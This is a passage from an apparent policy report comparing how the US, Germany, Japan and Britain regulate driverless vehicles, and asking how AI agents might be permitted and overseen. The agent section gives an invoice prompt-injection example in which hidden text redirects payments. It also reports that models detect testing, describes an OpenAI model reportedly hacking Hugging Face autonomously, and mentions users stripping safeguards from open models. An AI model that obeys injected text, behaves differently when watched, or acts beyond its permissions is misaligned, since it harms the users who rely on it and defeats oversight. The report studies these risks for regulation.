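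Companies also send their crash reports to the California DMV, including the parts that NHTSA keeps confidential. If NHTSA withdrew its crash-reporting order, companies in California would still have to follow the June 2025 version. The DMV also requires each vehicle in commercial service to save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form nobody can alter, and the company must keep the data for three years.

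Unlike NHTSA, California requires companies to report even when they have had no crashes. This takes little effort, and a false report of no crashes is easier to prove and punish than a failure to report. The public can request the reports, but companies may redact business secrets if they justify each redaction.

### Germany and Japan: keep the data until someone asks

Section 1g of the German Road Traffic Act lists 13 kinds of data that the keeper has to store, including the quality of the vehicle's radio link and each time somebody switched the autonomous function on or off. The keeper must save them when:

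- the technical supervisor intervenes;
- there is an accident or a near-accident;
- the vehicle swerves or changes lane unexpectedly;
- something malfunctions.

This list is broader than the American one because it includes near-accidents. But the keeper has to send the data to KBA only if KBA asks for it. If the invented hospital shuttle brakes just short of a child, the keeper must save the record, but KBA may never learn of it. The duty to save data is most useful after the police, a passenger or a newspaper has alerted KBA to a problem.

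The maker must inform KBA and the state authority immediately if it discovers that someone has tampered with a vehicle's electronics or radio link. This is the only thing it must report without being asked. KBA may share non-identifying data with universities and public bodies for research, but Germany has no public crash database comparable to NHTSA's.

Japan's safety standards require automated vehicles to carry a device that records how the driving system was operating. After a crash, the supervisor or the person sent to the scene must report it to the police immediately. The prefectural commission that granted the permit can demand further reports from the operator and inspect its premises.

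These duties help the police establish what happened, but they don't ensure that operators elsewhere learn from it. In 2020 Japan therefore set up an expert committee to study crashes of automated vehicles and recommend ways to prevent them. The committee initially lacked the legal powers of the Japan Transport Safety Board, which can compel evidence after air, rail and ship accidents. The transport ministry's 2025 interim summary discussed how to investigate such crashes properly.

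### Britain and the UN: watch the whole fleet

The Automated Vehicles Act requires the minister to assess each year how authorised vehicles perform on the road against the safety principles, and to publish the conclusions. Under the Act, the government can also require companies to collect and share data, and can demand documents and answers when it suspects a breach.

Yearly reports come too late for the government to stop a dangerous update, so it will also need quick reports of serious incidents. Regulations that are not yet in place will set the deadlines and details. Until then, holders of the interim passenger permit must publish reports on their services, particularly on how they protect passengers and meet the needs of disabled and older people.

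The new UN regulation requires manufacturers to promptly report serious safety events to the authority that approved the vehicle, and to report periodically on how their vehicles perform in use. Authorities can share this information with each other.

### A count needs a denominator

Suppose one company reports 100 crashes in a year and another reports 10. If the first drove 50 million miles and the second drove 1 million, the first had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 10. By this measure, the first company was five times safer, even though it reported more crashes.

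NHTSA does not collect mileage or fleet size under its crash-reporting order, so nobody can calculate crash rates from its files alone. In response to the investigation, Avride said its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, which may be true but cannot be confirmed from the federal data.

California's mileage reports fill this gap within the state. They don't make every comparison fair, since a mile on an empty road at night is easier to drive than a mile past a school at lunchtime. But total miles are simple to report and hard to dispute, so NHTSA could easily add them to its order.

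### Near misses leave no trace

In 2025, Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. This is among the most dangerous driving mistakes, because children may be crossing in front of the bus. But The Machine Record notes that Waymo reported no collisions, so the crash order did not require the company to report these incidents.

According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the federal investigation into Waymo's school bus incidents followed a video from Atlanta. NHTSA later counted many such incidents but has not published the total. If nobody had filmed the car, the agency might have learned of the fault only after a child was hurt.

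California's hard-braking reports are meant to catch some near misses. A company must report when a test vehicle decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and slows by at least 11 km/h. Several such events at one junction could reveal a problem before anyone is injured.

But the rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which leaves out most residential streets, where children and cyclists are common. Companies do not have to file regular reports on commercial service, although a company applying for its first deployment permit must submit the previous year's events. Hard braking also shows only the dangers that the software detected, so these reports would miss a car that drove past a stopped school bus without braking.

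Regulators could catch that kind of mistake by listing the most dangerous traffic violations and requiring companies to search their recordings for them. The car that made the mistake may not have recognised the stop arm, but newer software or a person reviewing the video could. California already has a weaker version of this, under which it can ask a company to identify all incidents of a certain type after a credible report, including a report on a public website. However, somebody outside the company has to notice the first incident.

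### Reports that can cost a company its permit

The California DMV receives the reports and can also restrict or suspend the permit. This lets it act quickly when a report reveals a problem, but it also gives companies a reason to withhold damaging information, as California accused Cruise of doing in 2023. The state can now suspend a permit if a company submits misleading data.

Penalties work fairly well for serious crashes, because people outside the company know about them. A hospital, a tow-truck driver and the police may all have records that contradict the company's account. Penalties work less well for near misses, which are often recorded only in the company's own data. An engineer who finds 40 near misses may hesitate to write a memo that could get the fleet taken off the road.

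Aviation deals with this by separating some reporting from punishment. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. NASA has no power over a pilot's licence, so pilots have less to fear from reporting honestly.

Britain's Act applies a similar idea to investigations. Inspectors will investigate selected incidents involving automated vehicles to find their causes and reduce future risks, not to establish blame. They can compel people to provide evidence. The police and the regulator can still pursue their own cases. Inspectors who learn of an immediate danger should be able to warn the regulator, even if that makes some companies less open with them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does comparable work, but it investigates only a small share of road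 crashes. Claimants cannot use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

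## What happens when an approved vehicle goes wrong, and have the regimes worked?

Reports of failures matter only if an authority can act on them. Nearly all the experience with such action comes from the United States, where most of the driverless vehicles covered here operate. California stopped the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. Waymo later had to recall its software because its cars drove past stopped school buses, and in 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways.

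### Cruise, October 2023

In August 2023, a week after California let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries. Regulators normally want a car to pull over after a crash, but the software had not detected that the woman was underneath.

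Cruise staff met the DMV and NHTSA the next day and did not mention the dragging. Cruise later said it had played the whole video, while the DMV said the footage it saw ended at the first stop. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find a deliberate plan to deceive.

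On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect. The DMV said that the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise could still test with a driver aboard. Two days later it stopped driverless operations in every state, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars.

The penalties followed in 2024:

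- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission;
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports;
- a $500,000 criminal fine, for a false report to federal investigators.

The fines came to about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors, Cruise's owner, had spent on the company. Losing permission to operate was much more expensive. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The suspension was probably not the only cause, but it left Cruise without its main market while Waymo kept growing.

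### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's software has to wait behind a stopped school bus, but it is also designed to avoid holding up buses. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, and later federal filings give this sequence:

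- **Mid-September 2025:** Waymo installs the update across most of its fleet.
- **22 September:** A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it. Waymo's own monitoring picks this up.
- **October:** NHTSA opens an investigation, and Waymo's engineers find the cause.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installs a fix on all 3,067 affected driving systems.
- **10 December:** Waymo files the recall.

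Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo kept driving. The district could not force Waymo to stop because Texas does not let local authorities regulate automated vehicles.

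Owners usually take recalled cars to a workshop, but in this case every car had the fix more than three weeks before the recall began. The recall still required Waymo to describe the fault publicly and to provide a remedy that NHTSA could check.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the company's fix for school bus safety violations had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

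The fix did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 50, 60% would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three-quarters. NHTSA has not published the numbers needed to calculate the actual change. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a citation requires a witness or a camera.

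NHTSA never gave Waymo permission to operate, so it has no permit to suspend. It can still demand information, seek fines and order a further recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

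### The freeway ban, November 2026

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on a recall in June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software.

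Waymo cars again drove into closed freeway lanes in autumn. The federal recall notice lists eight cases between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

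On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo may still drive on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

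Waymo then paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, although the DMV has no power there. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that it has set no date for lifting the ban.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand at junctions, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The ban still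 appeared to be in force in early December.

In June, Waymo itself had announced its return to the freeways. This time the DMV decides when the cars go back, so the order has a practical effect even though Waymo had stopped voluntarily elsewhere.

### Between a letter and a shutdown

The three cases cover most of the measures available to American authorities.

| Measure | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
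| Inquiry | Company must supply data and answers | School bus query, 2026 |
| Limit on place | Fleet stays off certain roads | Waymo freeway ban, 2026 |
| Limit on fleet size | Fewer vehicles on the road | Cruise, August 2023, at the DMV's request |
| Suspension | Driverless service stops | Cruise, October 2023 |
| Recall | Maker must fix a fault in every affected vehicle | Cruise in 2023, Waymo in 2025 and 2026 |

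Limits on speed and weather fall in the middle of this range, and a company can also impose them on itself. After its cars drove onto flooded roads in spring 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA.

In April 2026, California added steps to its rules between leaving a permit alone and suspending or revoking it. Until then, those had been the DMV's main formal choices. The DMV gave only public safety as its reason for the change and did not mention Cruise, but the Cruise case shows why the steps were needed. When the DMV wanted Cruise to run a smaller fleet in August 2023, it had to ask, and a less cooperative company could have refused.

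The gap would have become more serious as fleets grew. Suspending Waymo altogether over freeway closures would have ended more than a million trips a month in California. Many of those passengers would have switched to human-driven cars, which on current evidence are more likely to crash. A regulator whose only option is full suspension may wait too long to use it.

A partial ban can also be too narrow, because the same fault may occur outside the banned area. Software that misreads cones at 65 mph may misread them on a city street too, though the lower speed leaves more time to stop. The DMV should therefore ask Waymo for evidence about street closures as well.

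The other countries have comparable powers but little experience using them. German authorities can add conditions or suspend an operating area, Japanese commissions can suspend or revoke a permit, and the British minister will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

Japan's best-known incident was minor. In October 2023, one of the Eiheiji carts touched a parked bicycle because its camera software had been trained on too few pictures of bicycles without riders. The slow carts were out of service for about five months, until March 2024, whereas Waymo returned to freeways after five weeks. This difference does not prove that Japan's authorities are stricter, because a village can more easily go without its cart than a company can go without revenue.

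### Four very different results

| Place | Rules for driverless vehicles since | Driverless passenger services | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2018 (California) | Large commercial services | Waymo alone: 4,488 vehicles, 15 metropolitan areas |
| Japan | April 2023 | Small services, mostly on fixed routes | Permits in fewer than a dozen places by spring 2025 |
| Germany | July 2021 | None in regular operation by April 2026 | About 250 test vehicles for levels 3 and 4 |
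| Britain | May 2026 (interim permits) | None known by December 2026 | London's first service still has drivers |

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Japan's government aimed to have driverless services in about 50 places by March 2026 and in at least 100 by March 2028. Even if Japan met both targets, its small buses on short routes would carry far fewer people than Waymo does.

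Germany's KBA stated on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in the country had level 4 approval. About 15 bus and shuttle projects were running as tests, according to the Bundestag's research services. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz planned to launch robotaxis for business customers during 2026, but a passenger service in Hamburg still had safety drivers aboard in July.

Germany has so far had no scandal like the one at Cruise. This is weak evidence that German law works well, because no vehicle has yet driven under a full approval.

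### Why is Germany behind?

One common explanation is that every operating area needs its own approval. In a study by the research institute Fraunhofer IAO, companies said they feared that procedures would differ between states. But KBA must approve a vehicle before a state can approve an area for it, and in April no company had that vehicle approval. So area approvals can only have held Germany back by making companies expect trouble later, which could have discouraged them from starting.

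Industry most often blames the lack of harmonised rules. Bitkom and the car parts supplier Continental both want common rules across Europe and beyond. This explanation is good for private cars, because a maker has to recover its development costs in many countries, but weaker for robotaxis. A 2022 study by innocam.NRW, a mobility research network, suggested that a ride service might pay for itself within one country, and Waymo expanded in the United States even though rules differ between states. The parliament's researchers point out that the studies rely heavily on industry opinion, so their agreement with industry is not fully independent evidence.

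Bitkom and Continental also want the EU to lift its limit of 1,500 vehicles a year for small series. At that rate, a company would need about three years to build a fleet the size of Waymo's. The limit might deter a company from investing in a production line, but it cannot explain why Germany did not have even 50 approved vehicles.

Demand seems more important, at least for private cars. KBA approved level 3 systems from Mercedes-Benz and BMW, which cost buyers about €6,000 extra and worked at up to 95 km/h in the Mercedes-Benz and 60 km/h in the BMW. In early 2026 both companies dropped the systems from their new models, citing high costs and too few interested customers. Approval alone was evidently not enough to create a market, but people who will not pay €6,000 for such a system may still order a robotaxi. Germany is also big enough for a first robotaxi service, since it has four cities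 with more than a million people and San Francisco has only about 800,000.

Where the developers are based probably explains more than any of these. Waymo grew out of a Google project that began in 2009, and it opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, nine months before Germany's Act came into force. No German company had a comparable system ready then. Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the German truck maker Daimler Truck, does most of its testing outside Germany.

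### What German companies want, and what American critics fear

Not all German companies blame the law. VDV, the association of public transport companies, thinks driverless vehicles could already go into regular operation, with only details to settle. For example, it says an update that only improves comfort should not require the whole system to be examined again. Fraunhofer IAO similarly concluded that the legal framework was sufficient but the procedures needed work.

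Others want fewer duties. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride service company, says Europe focuses too much on regulation and that the United States and China benefit from a leaner approach. Continental wants lighter duties to monitor vehicles, a request regulators should treat with special care after the San Francisco power cut. But Volkswagen itself has proposed extra rules that would require companies to write part of the driving software in Europe and keep the data there. These rules would also hinder its American and Chinese rivals.

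Critics of the American states' approach say the public is taking part in an experiment. Before California expanded robotaxi service in August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief complained that the cars had got in her crews' way dozens of times that year. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wants vehicles to pass a federal test of what they can detect before companies may sell them. The critics can point out that all three faults came to light in traffic, and that Waymo's first fixes for the school bus and construction zone faults did not fully work.

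This is a strong argument for checking remedies more thoroughly, but a stricter examination before launch might not have caught these faults. Waymo's cars had been driving without anyone at the wheel for years when an update introduced the school bus problem. Germany's requirement that KBA approve every change would have delayed that update, but KBA would have found the fault only if its tests included a car waiting long enough behind a school bus.

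### What four countries can prove

Four countries are enough to refute simple claims about how regulation affects driverless services. Germany shows that passing a law early does not guarantee such services. California has stricter rules than Texas or Arizona but also has one of the largest driverless services in the world, so a demanding permit procedure does not prevent them.

Comparisons between countries cannot show how much each cause contributed. The United States has lighter federal rules, the leading developers and a large market, so comparing it with Germany cannot separate the effects of these three causes. The causes also influence one another, since developers choose where to test partly because of the rules, and legislators write rules partly because developers are nearby. The countries also started at different times, and Britain's full system has not started.

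Following one company through several regimes would be more informative. Waymo is preparing a service in London and has been testing in Tokyo with drivers aboard. Its software already drives alone in 15 American metropolitan areas, although it has to learn to drive on the left for both cities. If Waymo can remove its drivers in London and Tokyo within a year or two, a shortage of capable developers becomes the better explanation for the slow start elsewhere. If its test results match those from its American cities and it still waits years for permission, the rules explain more of the delay.

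## How do AI agents differ from driverless vehicles, and who must approve them today?

A driverless vehicle does one job, driving along a road without hitting anyone, while a single AI agent may do jobs as different as booking a flight and changing a company's database. This difference affects what an authority could test before giving permission, what it could count afterwards and whom it could hold responsible.

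In another invented example, a small furniture shop subscribes to an agent that reads the shop's email, orders stock and pays suppliers. One company built the general-purpose model, a second wrote the software around it, and a third runs the payment service the agent connects to.

### What would the driving test be?

If the shop's owner types "sort out the late delivery", the agent could write to the supplier, cancel the order, buy similar chairs elsewhere or ask the bank to reverse the payment. All four are reasonable readings, and the wrong one could cost thousands of euros. The maker of the hospital shuttle can give KBA a catalogue of test scenarios because it knows roughly what happens on town streets, but the agent's maker would first have to guess what people will ask for.

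Driverless vehicles are also confined to roads, whereas an agent with internet access can try to reach almost any connected computer. In July 2026, US lawmakers introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". They cited a case in which OpenAI's models had inadvertently and autonomously hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

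Countries had driving tests long before robotaxis, so regulators could at least start from an agreed idea of a good driver. General office work has no such exam, but medicine does. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes the physician Eric Bressman, who said of an early prescribing pilot in Utah that the state had given "something that is not human a medical license". He and other experts want such systems to meet standards comparable to those for doctors. Those standards would give an examiner something to measure against, but only for the medical part of an agent's work.

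Models may also detect when they are being tested, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6.2 Astra in its November 2026 system card, a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks. Good behaviour in a test before approval is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

### Harm without a crash

Suppose a supplier adds 3% to every invoice and the agent pays without checking the agreed price. On purchases of €10,000 a month, the shop loses about €300 a month, and perhaps nobody notices until the accountant looks at the books a year later. If a different fault cost 50,000 shops €2 a month each, together they would lose €100,000 a month, and probably none of them would complain. Some harm doesn't show up in the accounts, such as when the agent sends a customer list to the wrong address.

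Road crashes are much easier to find than an AI agent's mistakes. The American crash-reporting order relies on events that somebody nearby will notice, such as an airbag deploying or a tow truck arriving. Few of an agent's mistakes produce such a signal.

Even if every mistake came to light, it would be unclear what to divide the total by, because agents have no standard unit like the miles a vehicle drives. Suppose an agent pays 200 invoices in a month for each of 50 shops and makes ten wrong payments, all for different shops. Its error rate is one in 1,000 if each payment counts separately, but one in five if paying a shop's invoices for the month counts as a single job. Both rates are correct, and a company applying for a permit would presumably quote the lower one. A regulator could prescribe a unit for invoices, but the same unit would not suit an agent that writes software or answers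 patients' questions.

### Whose agent is it, and where?

A robotaxi company that wants another thousand cars has to buy, equip and park them, so a city has warning before the fleet grows. The software company behind the shop's agent can start another thousand copies in minutes if it has the computing capacity. The copies may run in a data centre in Ireland for shops in Japan, and the company can move them overnight, so an approved operating area means little for them.

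AI agents also have no equivalent of a number plate. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi can use its plate to trace someone with insurance. A supplier who receives an order for 400 chairs from an agent sees an email address, which may reveal neither that software wrote the message nor who was running the software.

Once the supplier has found the shop, several companies may be able to blame one another. The developer could say that its model followed instructions, the software company that the owner allowed payments without confirmation, and the payment service that it carried out a valid order. Cars have many suppliers too, but type approval fixes the combination of parts before anyone sells the car, whereas an agent's parts are often combined only when the customer sets it up. The shop's agent can do little damage to the accounts if it has permission only to read them, but it can empty them if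 it has permission to pay, and the owner may change that setting long after any authority has finished examining the agent.

### Strangers who write to the agent

The agent has to read messages from people it should not obey. A fraudster could send the shop an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent to send future payments to a new bank account. The owner would see an ordinary invoice, but the agent might treat the hidden line as an instruction. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

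People can interfere with vehicles too, such as by putting a cone on a robotaxi's bonnet. But a vehicle can do most of its work without taking instructions from strangers, while the shop's agent has to read strangers' messages to do much of its work. An attacker can also try thousands of wordings in private, then send the one that works to every shop that uses the same agent.

This undermines the 3/*n* rule used earlier for test miles, which assumes that failures happen at random. If an agent handles 10,000 ordinary invoices without a mistake, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one ordinary invoice in about 3,300. But we learn almost nothing about how it will handle an invoice from a fraudster, who is looking for a case that the test missed.

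### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the developer may never know. If the furniture shop runs such a model on its own computer, there is no provider that an authority could order to switch the agent off.

Recalls depend on that kind of control. Waymo could send its school bus fix to every affected car because it had a link to all of them. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a better version, but it cannot replace the old one on other people's machines. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A supplier exchanging emails with a copy of the model could therefore learn little about that copy from a permit for the original.

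### Where agents are easier

In some respects, an agent is easier to supervise than a driverless vehicle. Its software can record each message it reads, each tool it uses and each payment it makes, and an investigator can read that record without inspecting a physical site or equipment.

Testers can also repeat an agent's work easily. They could copy the shop's books, replace the money with fake money and run the March payments thousands of times overnight, including the case that went wrong. The results would vary, because models can produce different outputs for the same request, but testers could learn from the differences. The copy of the shop's accounts can also be almost the same as the original, whereas a simulation of a street has to imitate rain, glare and tyres.

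Many of an agent's actions can also be undone or delayed, unlike a collision. The shop can restore a deleted file from a backup, or hold every payment to a new account for a day so that the owner has time to cancel it. But it cannot take back the customer list once the agent has sent it.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

None of the four countries appears to require a general permit for AI agents. The nearest thing to a driverless vehicle permit is a pilot in Utah, where an AI system from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments to adults. The system scans the patient's face, collects their medical history and selects a treatment. It is far narrower than a general-purpose agent because it can select only treatments approved in advance. But prescribing is consequential, and the state had to decide when the system could do it without a doctor's prior approval.

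According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can sign an agreement that relaxes a state rule for a company, but only together with the agency that regulates the field, here the Division of Professional Licensing. Outside clinicians and a working group of the state's medical board review the proposal first. The company must also supply a demonstration version that the office can attack to find weaknesses, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The agreement covers one named company, one product and a defined set of tasks.

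Nolla may prescribe creams and gels, but not tablets, for mild to moderate acne. It must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

Supervision then loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes from the company's announcement:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
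2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of 10% each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports shorter review intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The state's description matches the company's.

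To move up a stage, the system must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse event, and the state must approve the move in writing. The system returns to full review after a critical failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, which the company must report within 24 hours. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027 unless the state extends it, and the state can stop it earlier for any reason.

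The 95% threshold is a reasonable check on everyday quality. A system with a true agreement rate of only 90% would reach 95 out of 100 about one time in 17. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement in earlier real cases, so its system could narrowly fail by chance. The check on serious harm is much weaker. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no serious adverse events in 500 patients rules out only rates above about one in 170. The monthly sample would also be slow to find rare mistakes. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all five in more than half the months.

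Utah can accept this because it chose a task in which a wrong answer usually results in skin irritation. The office says it is less willing to test uses where the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. The pilots have so far not covered controlled substances or emergency care. The same three stages would not be nearly enough for heart drugs.

Utah also kept a person legally answerable, which is one of the roles a human driver had. Every prescription goes out under a physician's name and licence, patients can sue as before, and the company must be insured or able to cover claims itself. This makes it clear whom a patient can turn to. But in the third stage, the physician is answerable for ordinary prescriptions even though no physician has to look at nine out of ten of them. This arrangement suits the company but puts the physician it employs in an uncomfortable position.

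### A dispute with the medical board

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic has, since January 2026, renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions that a doctor had already treated. In an April letter, the state's medical board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

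The pilot continued, so the board can evidently give its view but not block the pilot, much like a German municipality when a state authority approves a shuttle route. The agreement did become stricter. Originally the system could leave full review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 within each group of medicines, and two drugs have come off the list. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, a seldom-used group could have left full review after only a handful of checks. California's test-mile rule for adding a motorway still has this weakness.

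It is less clear whether Utah's permission is enough. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device, and so might also need clearance from the federal Food and Drug Administration. The state office correctly says its agreements change only Utah's rules and leave federal powers untouched, but that doesn't settle whether the system needs federal clearance. In effect, Utah approves a supervised experiment with one use of the product, and the office stresses that an agreement is not an endorsement or approval of the product itself.

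### The federal government looks at models

The US government has so far focused on AI models rather than how they are used. Under an executive order of June 2026, it asks companies to show it powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The August testing framework is voluntary, and the government had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) nevertheless calls it licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. He may be right, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill can find a request hard to refuse. But outsiders cannot check what a model must do to pass, while Germany's requirements for a driverless shuttle are listed in a public annex.

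At the end of September, the White House added an accord with six leading developers and a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry it out. The industry may be allowed to set up its own safety standards body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Doubts have also arisen about the government's testers. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

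*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would give the review of AI models a legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the driverless vehicle industry wants Congress to override such laws for its vehicles.

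Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a permit. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Similarly, KBA can rely on a technical service but makes the decision itself.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards. The first version, from July 2026, had Republican sponsors. It would have required audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, but the revised version at least partly drops that aim.

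The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. That matters for agents because a developer's own staff may be the first to give a new model access to real systems. Driverless vehicles pose hardly any comparable risk, since a prototype on a private test track endangers few outsiders. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

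None of the three is law, and like the vehicle bills, any that this Congress leaves unfinished will have to start again.

For the furniture shop, these bills would leave most questions open. Under the MONITOR Act, an authority might establish that the model will not help someone attack a power grid, but it would not check whether the shop's agent pays the right supplier, or whether the owner should let it pay anyone. The one provision of the SAFE AI Act that applies after release would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The supplier with 400 unwanted chairs might be able to use it, depending on the final wording.

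States have acted faster. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws give the authorities useful information about what developers are doing, but they do not require developers to get a permit.

### The EU asks what the agent is for

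The EU's AI Act, which applies in Germany, covers agents through its rules on AI models and on how AI is used, although it does not mention them by name.

Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must notify the European Commission of such a model but do not need its permission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

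The Act's rules for uses apply to a list of high-risk purposes, such as selecting job applicants or judging whether someone is creditworthy. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and have it assessed against the requirements. Providers usually do this assessment themselves, so the method is closer to American self-certification than to KBA's approval. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

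A list of purposes works well for a program that does one thing, but the shop's agent is harder to classify. Paying invoices is not on the list, so the agent starts outside the high-risk rules. Then the owner forwards 60 job applications and asks for the best five. The same software is now being used for a purpose that the Act treats as high-risk. If the provider had ruled out such uses in its instructions, the shop itself could end up with the provider's duties, which few shopkeepers would expect.

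### Voluntary guidance for agents

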